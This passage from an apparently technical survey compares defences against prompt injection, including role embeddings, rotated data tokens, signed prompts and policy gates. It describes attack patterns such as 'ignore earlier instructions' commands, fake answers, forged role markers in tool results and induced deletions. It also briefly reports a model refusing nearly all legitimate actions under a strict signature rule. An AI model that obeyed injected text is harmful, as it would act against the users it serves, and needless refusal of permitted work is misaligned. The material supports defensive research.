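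All these probes need access to the model's internal computations, so a customer of a closed model depends on the provider to run them. Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 describes linear probes for flagging injected instructions. Operators of open-weight models can train their own probes, but they need new ones for each model because each model represents roles differently.

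## Giving the model role information outside the text

The software that serves a model has a record of who sent each message. When it builds the prompt, it usually reduces that record to a few marker tokens per message, and the model has to infer the source of all the words in between. Several research groups have tried to attach the role to every token in a form that text can't imitate. Most of these designs give the model a second list alongside the token ids, with one role for each token.

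In the weather conversation, every token of the service's result would then have the label "tool", including the Fahrenheit note and any forged header in front of it. The note's wording could still influence the model, but it couldn't change the label.

### How models learn roles by shortcuts

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give evidence that ordinary markers are too weak a signal. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on Wallace and colleagues' hierarchy training. They then tested it with system messages that told it when to refuse a request, placing a sentence that told it to ignore those limits in either the user message or the system message. The model should still have refused when the sentence came from the user, but not when it was in the system message, since the developer had then apparently lifted the limits. The fine-tuned model refused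 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 99.2% when it was in the system message, compared with 100% and 74% for the original model. The training had apparently taught the model to distrust the sentence wherever it appeared.

To keep attacks out of the training data, Wang and colleagues next trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read either as data for the system's task or as a separate request. In one example, the system's task is to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user asks what would happen if humans could live forever. The model should respond "Hypothetical" rather than answer the user's question. The table shows the percentage of attacks the trained model withstood when guarding a password or a system prompt.

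| Model | Gandalf Summarization | Gandalf Ignore | TensorTrust extraction | TensorTrust hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| After training | 90 | 86 | 33 | 33 |
| After training with swapped examples added | 94 | 94 | 96 | 72 |

Part of the improvement in the middle row seems to come from the model learning which kinds of task to obey. It followed a user's request to check grammar, probably because grammar checks had been system tasks in training. When Wang and colleagues swapped the system and user texts in their validation data, the model's replies hardly changed. They then added swapped examples to the training data, which produced the results in the last row.

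The model had also learned to follow whatever came first. Putting a general sentence such as "You are an AI assistant" before the system's real task lowered the model's success against one attack from 100% to below 50%. Putting blank tokens there had a similar but more gradual effect, as did changing only the position ids, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence.

More training examples can reduce both shortcuts, but Wang and colleagues expect a model to learn new ones as long as the prompt distinguishes system and user text so weakly. Edelman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their tiny transformers.

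### A gap in the position ids

Wang and colleagues' remedy strengthens the signal by changing the position ids. In a short prompt, the system message might take up positions 0 to 8, so that the user's header starts at position 9. They add a fixed number d to every position from that header on. If d is 500, the user's tokens would have positions 509, 510, 511 and so on. The order within each message stays the same, but every user token is now far from every system token.

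Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model on harmless examples numbered this way so that it learns what the gap means. They train only small additions to the parts of the attention layers that determine which tokens influence each other. The method needs no new tokens or role vectors. They report that it substantially improves role separation and makes the model rely less on the shortcuts. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and checked their results on Gemma-2-9b-it.

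This design suits a prompt with one system message and one user message. In a longer conversation with tool results, a gap would show the model that the role has changed but not which role comes next. Each role could perhaps have its own range of positions, though long conversations might then use up the positions the model can handle.

### Adding a role vector or rotating the token's own

A token id always gives the same input vector, so the word "Fahrenheit" starts out identical in a user's request and a stranger's web page. Two proposals change this vector according to the text's role.

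Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a learned role vector to it. Their method, ISE for short, has four roles: system, user, data and the model's own output. If E(x) is the ordinary vector of token x and S(h) is the vector of role h, the model receives

E(x) + S(h).

The model learns the four role vectors during fine-tuning, along with its other parameters. They add only 16,384 parameters to a model whose token vectors have 4,096 numbers.

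Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the vector instead. They distinguish only instructions from data. An instruction token keeps its vector, and a data token receives R·E(x), where R is a fixed rotation by 90 degrees. In practice, the software takes the numbers in pairs, swaps each pair and changes one sign:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …).

Suppose "Fahrenheit" is a single token with the vector (3, 1), and the learned role vectors are (0.5, 0) for the user and (−0.5, 1) for data. ASIDE treats the user's message as an instruction.

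| Method | "Fahrenheit" from the user | "Fahrenheit" from the weather service | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 0° |
| ISE | (3, 1) + (0.5, 0) = (3.5, 1) | (3, 1) + (−0.5, 1) = (2.5, 2) | about 23° |
| ASIDE | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | 90° |

ISE shifts all tokens of a role by the same amount, which is learned during training. ASIDE rotates a vector by a fixed angle without changing its length. Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles on Qwen3-8B, and 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

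A patent on "incompatible token sets" describes a more radical design, in which trusted and untrusted text have separate vocabularies. Zverev and colleagues considered learning a second vector for every token but rejected the idea because it would double the size of the embedding layer and require large amounts of training text with labelled roles, which ordinary web text doesn't have. The rotation lets the model reuse what it has already learned about each word.

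### Results for role vectors

Wu and colleagues tested ISE with four attacks that end a document with a command to print the word "hacked". The command appears alone or after an order to ignore earlier instructions, a run of line breaks, or a fake answer to the user's task. The fake answer is usually the most effective because it imitates the prompt's own headings and makes the task look complete.

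Llama 2 13B, trained only on harmless data, withstood 50.6% of these attacks with special delimiters and 66.4% when role vectors were added. Against the fake answer alone, adding role vectors raised the figure from 7.2% to 40.4%. Quality in ordinary use was nearly the same. The win rate on AlpacaEval, a general test of following instructions, was 72.1% with role vectors and 72.7% without them.

When the training data included attacks, the model withstood 99.2% of attacks with delimiters alone, so role vectors could hardly improve the result. They helped more when the attacker also put the command at the start of the document, which the training attacks hadn't done. In that case, the model withstood 90.3% of attacks with role vectors, compared with 82.9% with delimiters alone.

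Wu and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on Llama 3 8B, using separate system, user and data roles and imitating Wallace and colleagues' training. They rebuilt the training data because OpenAI could not share it. Role vectors improved average robustness by up to 18.7 percentage points, depending on the training data. With role vectors, one model complied with about 10% more harmless requests and two others with slightly fewer.

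Later tests of ISE gave conflicting results. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning*, found a large benefit, but Zverev and colleagues found almost none. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, of the four attacks against models trained on harmless data.

| Tested by | Model | Delimiters only | With ISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 49.4 | 33.7 |
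| Zverev and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 45.3 | 44.2 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 50.7 | 33.4 |
| Zverev and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3 | 42.1 |

All three groups trained on versions of the same dataset, Alpaca, so the difference is surprising. The learning rate may explain some of it, though nobody has tested this. Wu's and Ma's groups used a rate of 0.00002. Zverev and colleagues tried four rates up to 0.00002 and kept the model with the lowest error on held-out data. A role vector that has to be learned may barely develop at a low rate, whereas a fixed rotation is at full strength from the first step.

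The groups also found different effects of ISE on model performance. Ma and colleagues measured a drop in general ability from 84.2 to 78.6 points. In Zverev and colleagues' tests, ISE had the highest AlpacaEval score on all six models.

Ma and colleagues think a uniform shift is too crude and add a vector that also depends on the surrounding text. They compute it with two extra attention steps. In the first, each token can attend only to tokens with the same role, so an injected instruction can't influence how the model summarizes the user's request. The second combines the results across roles. This lowered the average attack success rate to 26.3% and kept general ability at 83.6 points, while adding 1.67% more parameters and 3.9% more running time.

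### Results for the rotation

Zverev and colleagues compared ASIDE with a baseline that used special delimiters and a system prompt explaining which part of the input was data. They fine-tuned six base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 51,800 instruction examples that contained no attacks. Each run took at most three hours on eight H100 processors.

The main measure, the separation score, comes from 9,160 tasks in which an unrelated instruction appears in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction when it is in the instruction part but not when it is in the data part. The table shows the results for four of the models, along with the success rates of two groups of attacks hidden in data. All figures are percentages, with the baseline first and ASIDE second.

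| Model | Separation score | Attacks in ordinary documents (BIPIA) | Attacks that print "hacked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 → 81.0 | 19.0 → 4.8 | 44.3 → 43.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 → 80.9 | 15.8 → 3.0 | 45.3 → 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 → 64.1 | 18.3 → 14.5 | 60.3 → 34.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 → 71.4 | 10.2 → 2.8 | 47.0 → 8.1 |

Averaged over all six models, the success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% for attacks in ordinary documents, and from 45.6% to 28.1% for attacks that try to make the model print "hacked". The large fall on Qwen3 8B is less certain, because the baseline's result varied between runs with a standard deviation of 29 points. For attacks in which the user tries to override the system's instruction, the success rate fell by about 9 points on two benchmarks, by less than 3 on a third and not at all on a fourth.

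Quality in ordinary use changed little, except on one measure for Mistral 7B. Its separation score rose by 44.1 points, more than any other model's, but the share of instructions it carried out at all fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues attribute the drop to an unreliable test, since Mistral's AlpacaEval score rose slightly. The other five models don't have this problem, so the improvement in separation doesn't depend on Mistral.

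With ASIDE's rotation, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy before the first layer, as expected, and accuracy stayed higher in later layers than with the other methods. With ISE, accuracy also started at 100% but later fell to about the baseline's level, which fits ISE's weaker results in the same study.

In the most convincing experiment, Zverev and colleagues took a trained ASIDE model and changed only the label of the injected instruction, by giving its words their unrotated vectors. The model then carried out the injection almost twice as often. The rotation itself clearly reduces obedience to injected instructions, and a wrong label removes much of that protection.

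### Separate streams for each role

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, change the prompt more fundamentally, replacing the single sequence of messages with something like a table that has one column for each role and one row for each time step. At each step, the model reads one token from each input column, such as the user's and a tool's, and writes one token in each output column, such as its reasoning and its answer. Cells can also be empty.

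Each new token may depend on all earlier rows in every column. If y(h, t) is the token in column h at step t, the model learns

p(y(h, t) | all tokens in all columns before step t),

and multiplies these probabilities over the columns and steps. Every column counts its own positions from zero. To distinguish the columns, the model adds a learned stream vector to each token's vector. This is the same formula as in ISE, with the column in place of the role.

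A weather service that writes into its own column can't end its message and start one from the user, because the format doesn't need markers between messages. The design has other purposes too, such as letting a model start searching while the user is still typing, or interrupt a user who describes mixing bleach with ammonia.

Changing to this format takes more work than adding a role vector. Hardly any natural text has several speakers in parallel columns, so Su and colleagues had other language models write the training conversations. They used a model to check that no column contained information from a later row, and filtered the results for quality. The server also has to support the new format. Su and colleagues report that the model generates text almost as fast as before, starts to reply much sooner, and resists prompt injection better. They attribute the better resistance to the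 clearer separation of input from the model's own words.

### Where the role label comes from

All these methods assume that the role is correct when it reaches the model. A server can take the role from the application's message list or infer it from the markers in the finished prompt. If the server infers it from the markers, anyone who can forge a marker may also be able to forge the role.

| Method | Source of the label | Effect of a forged marker on the labels |
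|---|---|---|
| ISE | the party that supplied each text | none |
| ASIDE | pairs of text and role set by the deployer | none, if the label covers the whole text |
| Position gap | the boundary between system and user text | depends on how the software finds the boundary |
| Parallel streams | the column through which a token arrives | none |
| Ma and colleagues | the chat template | possible, if the software reads the finished prompt |
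| Bolliger and Jäger | the delimiters in the prompt | can change the role of the text after it |

Zverev and colleagues describe the safe way to do this in the most detail. An email program gives the model a list of texts paired with labels, with the user's request labelled as an instruction and every email as data. The software tokenizes each text separately and makes a second list with a 0 for every instruction token and a 1 for every data token, so all of an email's tokens get a 1 whatever the email contains.

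During training, they give all special tokens the unrotated vector because these tokens mark the boundaries between blocks. A programmer who implements this by searching the prompt for special ids would also give the unrotated vector to a forged marker inside an email, which could defeat the method. The code has to choose the vector based on where the token came from, not on its id.

The last row of the table refers to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026), which combines ISE with new delimiter tokens on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its hierarchy has five levels: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool output. Each level has a start and an end token, and the software finds a token's level by "parsing the delimiter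 structure".

Suppose the weather service's result contains the developer level's start token, and the server encodes it with its reserved id. The parser may then give the developer's role vector to every word of the Fahrenheit note. This could make the attack more effective than in an ordinary model, where the forged marker would be the only false signal. Encoding message text separately, as Zhan and colleagues propose, prevents this as long as the parser identifies markers by their reserved ids and not by their text.

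Role vectors had a large effect in this system even though they contain no information that the delimiters lack. Bolliger and Jäger trained the model on pairs of good and bad replies to conflicts between levels. Their method requires a stronger preference for the good reply when a low level contradicts a high one. If level j contradicts level i, with k levels counted from 0 at the top, the required margin is proportional to (j − i)(k − 1 − i). A tool that contradicts the platform's rules gets a weight of 4 × 4 = 16, and a tool that contradicts the user gets 1 × 1 = 1.

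With these margins, the model followed the higher level in 83.8% of conflicts, averaged over all ten pairs of levels, compared with 81.4% for ordinary preference training. The effect of the role vectors was tested by comparing models with and without them, both using a simpler margin proportional to j − i. Removing the vectors lowered the share of correctly resolved conflicts only from 71.9% to 67.7%, but raised the share of harmless requests refused from 2.4% to 57.6%. Without role vectors, the model seems to have treated almost any prompt with many delimiters as suspicious.

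When they rewrote the conflicts as plain text without any delimiters, their best model still got 79.3% right, so it must have identified many platform rules and tool results by their content. A high score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the labels. Chen and colleagues' conflicts would be a better test because either instruction can take either role.

Ma and colleagues also take their labels from the chat template, because it already shows each part's role. This is safe if the software records the role as the template inserts each message. If the software instead searches the finished prompt for headers, the labels have the same weakness as Bolliger and Jäger's.

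Most servers would need changes before they could supply safe labels. llama.cpp, for example, flags message text the same way whether it comes from a system prompt or a tool result. The flag would also have to include the role, and the server would have to keep it until the text reaches the model. Even then, an email that a user pastes into a request would get the user's label.

### The argument that instructions and data are inseparable

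Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that no amount of training can give an ordinary model perfect protection. They compare the problem to buffer overflows, attacks in which a computer runs an attacker's data as program code because both share the same memory. Programmers needed about thirty years and several layers of defence to contain these attacks.

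They define a model as having semantic-faithful control if untrusted texts with the same meaning always lead it to the same decisions about refusing, calling tools and writing to memory. For example, a request in plain English and the same request in an encoded form must lead to the same decisions. The texts may still influence those decisions through their meaning.

Their argument has three main steps:

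1. Instructions and data share words, and a shared word has the same vector in both. An observer who sees only a representation must therefore sometimes guess its source wrongly. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error is ½(1 − TV), where TV measures how different the two sets of representations are, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely separate. With a TV of 0.8, the observer would be wrong at least 10% of the time.
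2. The model's attention mixes untrusted text into the computation that decides whether to refuse or call a tool. It has to, or the model couldn't answer questions about the text.
3. A text can have endlessly many encodings, and training covers only some of them. Correct behaviour on those doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

From this, Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee the property.

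The argument's first step is true of single words, but a model reads words in context, and after a few layers the same word can have very different representations in a system message and in a tool result. For these contextual representations, Pant and colleagues simply assume that the two sets overlap. They also let the attacker use every token in the vocabulary, including the role markers, and say that this makes markers forgeable. This assumption fits a server that encodes message text carelessly. If the server instead splits forged markers into ordinary subwords, an attacker can't produce the reserved ids, and Edelman and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can then find every role exactly, even though it uses the same vectors for instructions and data.

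Pant and colleagues' measurements do little to support the assumption. They collected published system prompts and 50,000 user messages and found that 62 to 82% of the tokens in the system prompts also occur in the user messages. This confirms only that both are written in ordinary language. They then compared the internal representations of 300 texts from each collection in Llama 3.1 8B, using a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance was 0.61 at the start, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at the last layer measured. They take these values as evidence of overlap, but the distance doesn't measure overlap, since two sets with no points in common can produce similar values. The comparison also doesn't separate the role of a text from its topic and style.

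In a third test, the authors put an ordinary question about investments in front of five known kinds of attack. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused all the harmful requests. Only the length and framing of the replies changed, which they acknowledge doesn't violate their property. They also mention that people can remove a model's refusals by editing its weights, but a person who sends text to a model can't do that.

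Even if every assumption holds, the theorem shows only that training can't guarantee good behaviour on texts it didn't cover. The proof's conclusion that the property fails on such a text doesn't follow, because a model can behave correctly without a guarantee. Pant and colleagues themselves say that the result excludes only perfect prevention and that imperfect defences are still worth having.

Semantic-faithful control is also different from obeying an instruction hierarchy. A model that sends money whenever a tool result contains an instruction to do so, in any language or encoding, would have semantic-faithful control because it treats texts with the same meaning the same way. But it would fail to rank tool output below the user.

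Pant and colleagues name ASIDE as an early example of the separation they think is necessary, because text can't change its own rotation. ASIDE's results support part of this. Instructions and data can be reliably distinguished at the model's first layer, and changing the label changes the model's behaviour. But attacks still succeeded against every ASIDE model, because the rotation marks which words are data but doesn't force the model to treat them as data. The second and third steps of the argument also apply to ASIDE, since data still influences its decisions and can still be encoded in endlessly many ways. To escape the argument, a design would have to take some decisions away from the model, for example by having separate software approve tool calls.

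### Forged markers and use in practice

Edelman and colleagues observe that researchers hadn't tested these defences against forged markers. That has only partly changed, because the fake answers in the tests of ISE and ASIDE imitate a prompt's headings in plain text, which is a mild form of the same attack. ASIDE didn't reliably stop it. When the attacker put such text at both ends of a document, Llama 3.1 8B withstood it in 15.9% of cases with ASIDE, 14.9% with the baseline and 1.4% with ISE.

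Ma and colleagues tested a subtler version, in which a tool result contains a statement that the user is satisfied, followed by a new task. When the training data contained no attacks, this version succeeded in 56.7% of cases against delimiters alone, 57.5% against ISE and 44.9% against their own method. But their attacker doesn't know the chat template, so this isn't a test of forged markers either. Bolliger and Jäger did not test attacks designed against their system, although their parser makes forged delimiters an obvious danger.

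A proper test would repeat Zhan and colleagues' comparison on a model with role labels. It would insert a forged header into a tool result, once with reserved ids and once as ordinary subwords, with the correct tool label on every token both times. If the label works as intended, the reserved ids should make little difference. The outcome is hard to predict for ASIDE, because a forged marker would have a rotated vector that never appeared at a real boundary in training.

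No developer seems to have announced a production model with a separate role channel. The open-weight formats described earlier, from gpt-oss to DeepSeek-V4, give the model token ids and mark roles with some of those tokens. Wu and colleagues and Zverev and colleagues trained models of at most 13 billion parameters on single exchanges, so it isn't known how well role labels work in a long agent conversation. A finished model also needs fine-tuning to learn what the labels mean, and every server that runs it has to pass them along.

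## Signing prompts and verifying them in code

Role labels are only as reliable as the software's record of who sent each message. A simple chat application keeps that record itself. But agents also read memory files written weeks earlier and messages relayed by other agents, and someone could have altered or forged these before the agent reads them. Several proposals use cryptography to let software check where this text came from.

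### What a signature proves, and who can check it

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string that almost certainly changes if even one character of the text changes. Anyone can compute a hash, so a matching hash shows only that a text is the same as an earlier copy. To show who sent the text, the sender has to use a secret key. With a digital signature, the sender signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. An HMAC (hash-based message authentication code) mixes a secret key into the hash, and only someone with the same key can check it. Both methods show that a holder of the secret key approved exactly these characters, but not that the text is true or harmless.

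Ordinary code can check a signature exactly, either before it builds the prompt or before it carries out an action the model requests. A language model can't do this reliably, because it would have to perform a long calculation without error on characters it receives only as tokens. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses this weakness to test whether models call a tool when they need one. The test prompts request hashes from made-up algorithms, because the paper assumes, without measuring it, that a model may have memorized the hash of "hello" but can't know these.

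A hash in the prompt is just more text to the model. The model can notice that two hashes differ, but it can't tell whether either is correct. It could run a program to verify a signature, but the attacker's text can still persuade it to ignore the result. For an HMAC, the model would also need the secret key, which an attacker might get it to reveal.

In *Prompt Fencing* (2025), a gateway rejects prompts with invalid or missing signatures, and the model only has to respect the trust rating attached to each part of the prompt. However, the prototype simulates awareness of these ratings by giving the model instructions that explain them. A model that ignores its system message could ignore those instructions too.

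### Authenticated prompts

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, put the check at the point where an agent calls a tool. They turn every prompt into a signed record:

P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ).

The parent is the prompt this one was derived from, the policy defines what the agent may do, and σ is the agent's signature over all the other fields. Changing any field invalidates the signature.

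An agent usually breaks a request into smaller ones. For example, a request to analyze sales data might lead to a prompt to search a quarterly report. Each derived prompt carries the text, id and signature of its parent and of the user's original request, so the record doesn't grow as the chain gets longer.

A policy consists of allowed resources A, denied resources D and constraints C, such as read-only access. For a derived prompt, the software combines the policies of the parent, the tool and the organization:

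A(child) = A(parent) ∩ A(tool) ∩ A(organization)

D(child) = D(parent) ∪ D(tool) ∪ D(organization)

C(child) = the strictest of the three sets of constraints.

Suppose the user in the weather conversation allows the weather function and the calendar but denies email. The organization allows the weather function and email, and the tool adds no limits. A derived prompt may then use only the weather function. Email stays denied in every later prompt, whatever the weather service returns.

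A tool call goes through these steps:

1. The agent signs its request and attaches the derived policy.
2. A program in front of the tool, the policy enforcement point, looks up the agent's public key and verifies the signature.
3. The program fetches the tool's and the organization's policies and combines them with the attached one.
4. It refuses the call if the combined policy denies the resource or doesn't list it as allowed.
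5. Otherwise the tool runs and signs its result.

These checks don't involve the model. Rajagopalan and Rao also protect the agent's history with a chain of hashes. Each new hash is computed from the previous hash, the request's signature and the tool's result, so a later change to the history breaks the chain.

They prove that permissions never grow along a chain of derived prompts and that denials stay in force. The proofs are short, since an intersection can't add resources and a union can't remove any. But the proofs assume that the software computed every policy by these rules, and the published steps for the enforcement point don't check this. The enforcement point verifies the caller's signature and then accepts the attached policy. An agent that signed a broader policy than its parent's would pass this check, and only the tool's and the organization's rules would limit it.

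Elsewhere, Rajagopalan and Rao say that verification includes the parent's signature. That signature also covers the parent's policy, which isn't among the fields listed for a derived prompt, so the enforcement point would have to get the parent's full record from another source.

The paper's strongest claim is 100% detection across six kinds of attack, with no false positives. The evidence is thin, so this figure is better read as a description of what the design should do. The paper names no models, gives no number of trials and postpones the evaluation details until after acceptance. An appendix lists 24 attacks with the check that should stop each one. Five of them rephrase a forbidden request, and the check for these relies on a language model's judgment of whether the request still fits the user's intent. The paper itself classes this layer as advisory. One of the five depends on a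 vote among three models, which the paper elsewhere lists as future work.

Even a perfect implementation would let the Fahrenheit note through. The weather service returned it, so the service's signature is valid and the hash chain records it correctly. Following the note also wouldn't violate the policy. Authenticated prompts can limit which tools an agent uses, but they don't determine whose instructions it follows within those limits.

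### Hashes in the tags around a message

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov et al., 2025) proposes a security layer for agents, which it compares to HTTPS. The software wraps each user message and tool result in tags that name the source and contain an eight-character hash of the message's origin, content and metadata. It can check the hash before the model reads the message, and reject the message if the hash doesn't match.

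This check could detect later changes to a stored message, but only if the hash depends on a secret key. Neelou and colleagues liken the method to signing requests with an HMAC, but they don't specify a key. Without one, anyone who alters the message can also compute a new hash.

The hash then stays in the prompt, where it has little effect. In one of their examples, an assistant reads 1,337 emails, one of which contains an injected command. The tool result still has a hash, because the tool really did return that email. The assistant ignores the command because it follows a separate instruction in the prompt to distrust external content. At most, the hash might help a model notice an imitated closing tag with the wrong characters.

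HTTPS works because the browser checks the cryptography and can refuse the connection. The equivalents in A2AS are the check before the prompt reaches the model and the "behavior certificates", which are enforced in code and list the tools and files an agent may use. The rest of A2AS depends on how the model responds to the tags. Neelou and colleagues write that their defensive instructions significantly reduce attack success, but they report no experiments and leave benchmarking for later.

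### Secret words and tags

Earlier proposals relied on the model even more. *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) uses a secret word as its "signature". One model replaces "delete" in the user's commands with "toeowx", and another turns only that word into a real deletion command, so an ordinary "delete" in an email has no effect. A real signature is valid only for the text it signs, but anyone who learns this word can put it into any message, so it is actually a password.

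Suo tested a single command on two models, GPT-4 and a fine-tuned ChatGLM-6B. No attack succeeded, but the attackers sent only ordinary requests to delete something and never tried to learn the secret word. The fine-tuned model also handled only 73% of the user's own multilingual commands correctly.

*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses an HMAC to generate five new tags for every request. Two mark the user's instruction and the external text. The other three mark the model's reasoning, its answer to the user, and its answers to any other instructions it finds. The model may respond to an injected instruction, but it should do so inside the tags for other instructions. A program then passes on only the text inside the tags for the user's answer.

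The program never recomputes the HMAC, so five random strings would work equally well. An attacker can't guess the tags but doesn't need to, because the model has them and might put the attacker's answer under the wrong one. Attacks designed to make this happen in FATH never succeeded on GPT-3.5, but they succeeded in 26 to 34% of cases on Llama 3 8B, compared with 60 to 98% without any defence.

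Removing the secret tags on GPT-3.5 raised the success rate of these attacks to between 6 and 18%. Removing the instructions on how to sort the answers raised it to between 34 and 56%, so the defence seems to have depended more on the model following those instructions than on the tags being secret. The defence also lowered the quality of ordinary answers, from 7.9 to 6.9 points out of 10 on GPT-3.5 and from 8.3 to 6.7 on Llama 3.

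### Signed records and limited permissions

Newer proposals mostly leave the model out of the verification. *HDP* (2026) attaches a signed record of which person delegated a task to an agent. It is meant for accountability and, according to its description, "does not prevent prompt injection at the semantic level". *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) adds a gate that allows only actions matching a signed template. It proves that, except with negligible probability, an attacker must break the signature scheme or the hash function to get any other action past the gate. The proof does not cover an attacker who steers the model towards a harmful permitted action.

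Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, measured how often this happens. Leong's software checks the HMAC, age and one-time number of every record before the record reaches the model. A second check allows a deletion only if the application has issued a token for that folder. Leong ran 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The software rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, outdated, reused or unsigned. Leong points out that this tests whether the program works correctly, not how well it withstands an inventive attacker. In another test, a record dated ten minutes in the future passed as fresh because its age was negative, and Leong fixed the bug.

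The table covers validly signed records that contained a deletion request, as can happen when a trusted program signs a web page without interpreting its content.

| What the signed record asked for | Trials | Attempted deletions | Trials with a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| a deletion, with no token issued | 150 | 123 | 0 |
| a target outside the permitted folder | 36 | 31 | 0 |
| a path leading out of the folder | 36 | 21 | 0 |
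| a link leading out of the folder | 36 | 34 | 0 |
| a target inside the folder | 42 | 41 | 31 |

The models tried to delete files in most of these trials, and only the gate prevented it. The gate did not block deletions inside the permitted folder, since a deletion that an attacker caused looks the same as one that the user wanted. A length limit had cut off some of Claude's tool calls. With a higher limit, successful attacks in the last row rose to 36 of 42, and successful legitimate requests rose from 120 to 144 of 150.

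### From a verified record to token ids

Code verifies a record's signature before the chat template and tokenizer convert the record into the token ids the model reads. Either step can undo what the check established.

Leong's own test program has this problem because it builds the prompt from the string it submitted to the check, not from the stored record that passed. The trials therefore show that the software rejects bad records, but not that the model receives only verified text. The program also puts accepted records, including those from tools, into an assistant message that labels them as verified. On a model that ranks assistant messages above tool output, as gpt-oss does, this would give tool records more authority than their verified source deserves.

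A signature also doesn't stop a forged marker. If the weather service signs a result containing the text of a role marker, the signature is valid because the service did send that text. Signing therefore can't replace separate encoding, but the encoder can use signatures to identify the source of each text. The verified source could also determine the role vectors of ISE or ASIDE, though none of these proposals seems to do this.

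| Proposal | What code ensures | Where the guarantee ends | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated prompts | tool calls stay within the combined policy, if code checks the whole chain | misuse of a permitted tool | proofs; test results without details |
| A2AS | altered messages and forbidden actions can be blocked | the tags, which the model has to interpret | argument |
| Prompt Fencing | unsigned parts don't reach the model | the model may ignore a trust rating | prototype with simulated awareness |
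| Signed-Prompt | nothing cryptographic | anyone who learns the secret word can use it | small experiment |
| FATH | the user sees only text from one pair of tags | the model chooses what goes there | experiments on two models |
| *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* | actions fit a signed template | a harmful choice among permitted actions | proof |
| Leong's gate | bad records and deletions outside the folder fail | induced deletions inside the folder | sandbox trials |

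### How models respond to provenance cues

Software could also check a signature and tell the model the result in words. Two studies suggest that models respond to such statements, but not reliably.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, added a statement to the prompts of five open-weight models and labelled it either trusted or untrusted. Changing only the label changed the model's choice in 5.4% of cases when the statement contradicted the right action and 1.7% when it supported it. Models made errors in 6.7% of cases without the added statement, 9.5% with a contradicting statement labelled untrusted and 12.2% with one labelled trusted, so they discounted the untrusted text somewhat but didn't ignore it. The label was ordinary text in the prompt, so the study doesn't cover tool roles or other real channels.

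Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, studied agents that receive claims from other agents, such as a message that somebody has approved an expense. Each of 60 tasks had one version where the claim was true and one where it was false, and the agent couldn't see which one it had. A cue about the sender could therefore change only how willing the agent was to act. The table shows how often models requested the action when the claim was false, in percent.

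| Cue attached to the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| official-sounding wording | 0 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| sender's identity shown as verified | 0 | 0 | 98.3 |
| outdated or out-of-scope credentials | 0 | 0 | 46.7 |
| metadata that gives no authority | 0 | 83.3 | 95.0 |

Nemotron stopped acting when the prompt described the sender's identity as verified, which is hard to explain as trust in the sender. The metadata in the last row was a control that should have made no difference, but it raised Nemotron's rate to 83.3%, so Zhu and colleagues don't attribute the drop to identity verification. Claude never acted and Llama almost always did, which left little room for most cues to change their rates.

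In one of their earlier experiments, signed approvals made Claude and Nemotron 33 to 42 points more likely to act on a false claim, with similar increases for true ones. But those approvals showed both that the sender was genuine and that the sender had authority to approve, so these studies don't show what effect a verified identity has by itself.

Zhu and colleagues also gave models claims with invalid proofs of authorization. Nemotron requested the action in 52.1% of cases and Llama in 54.2%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude almost never did. The program in front of the tool blocked all of these requests, as its design guarantees. The models could detect some defects from the text, such as an outdated proof, but not a broken signature. An outdated proof lowered the request rate by 73 points on GPT-5.4 but only 3 on Llama.

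The program can't check whether a properly signed claim is true. When enough signers were compromised to produce a valid proof, Llama requested every action based on a false claim, and the program carried out all of them. Requiring two signatures out of three forces an attacker to compromise two signers, but it may make some models too cautious. Under that rule, Claude acted on only 0.8% of true claims.
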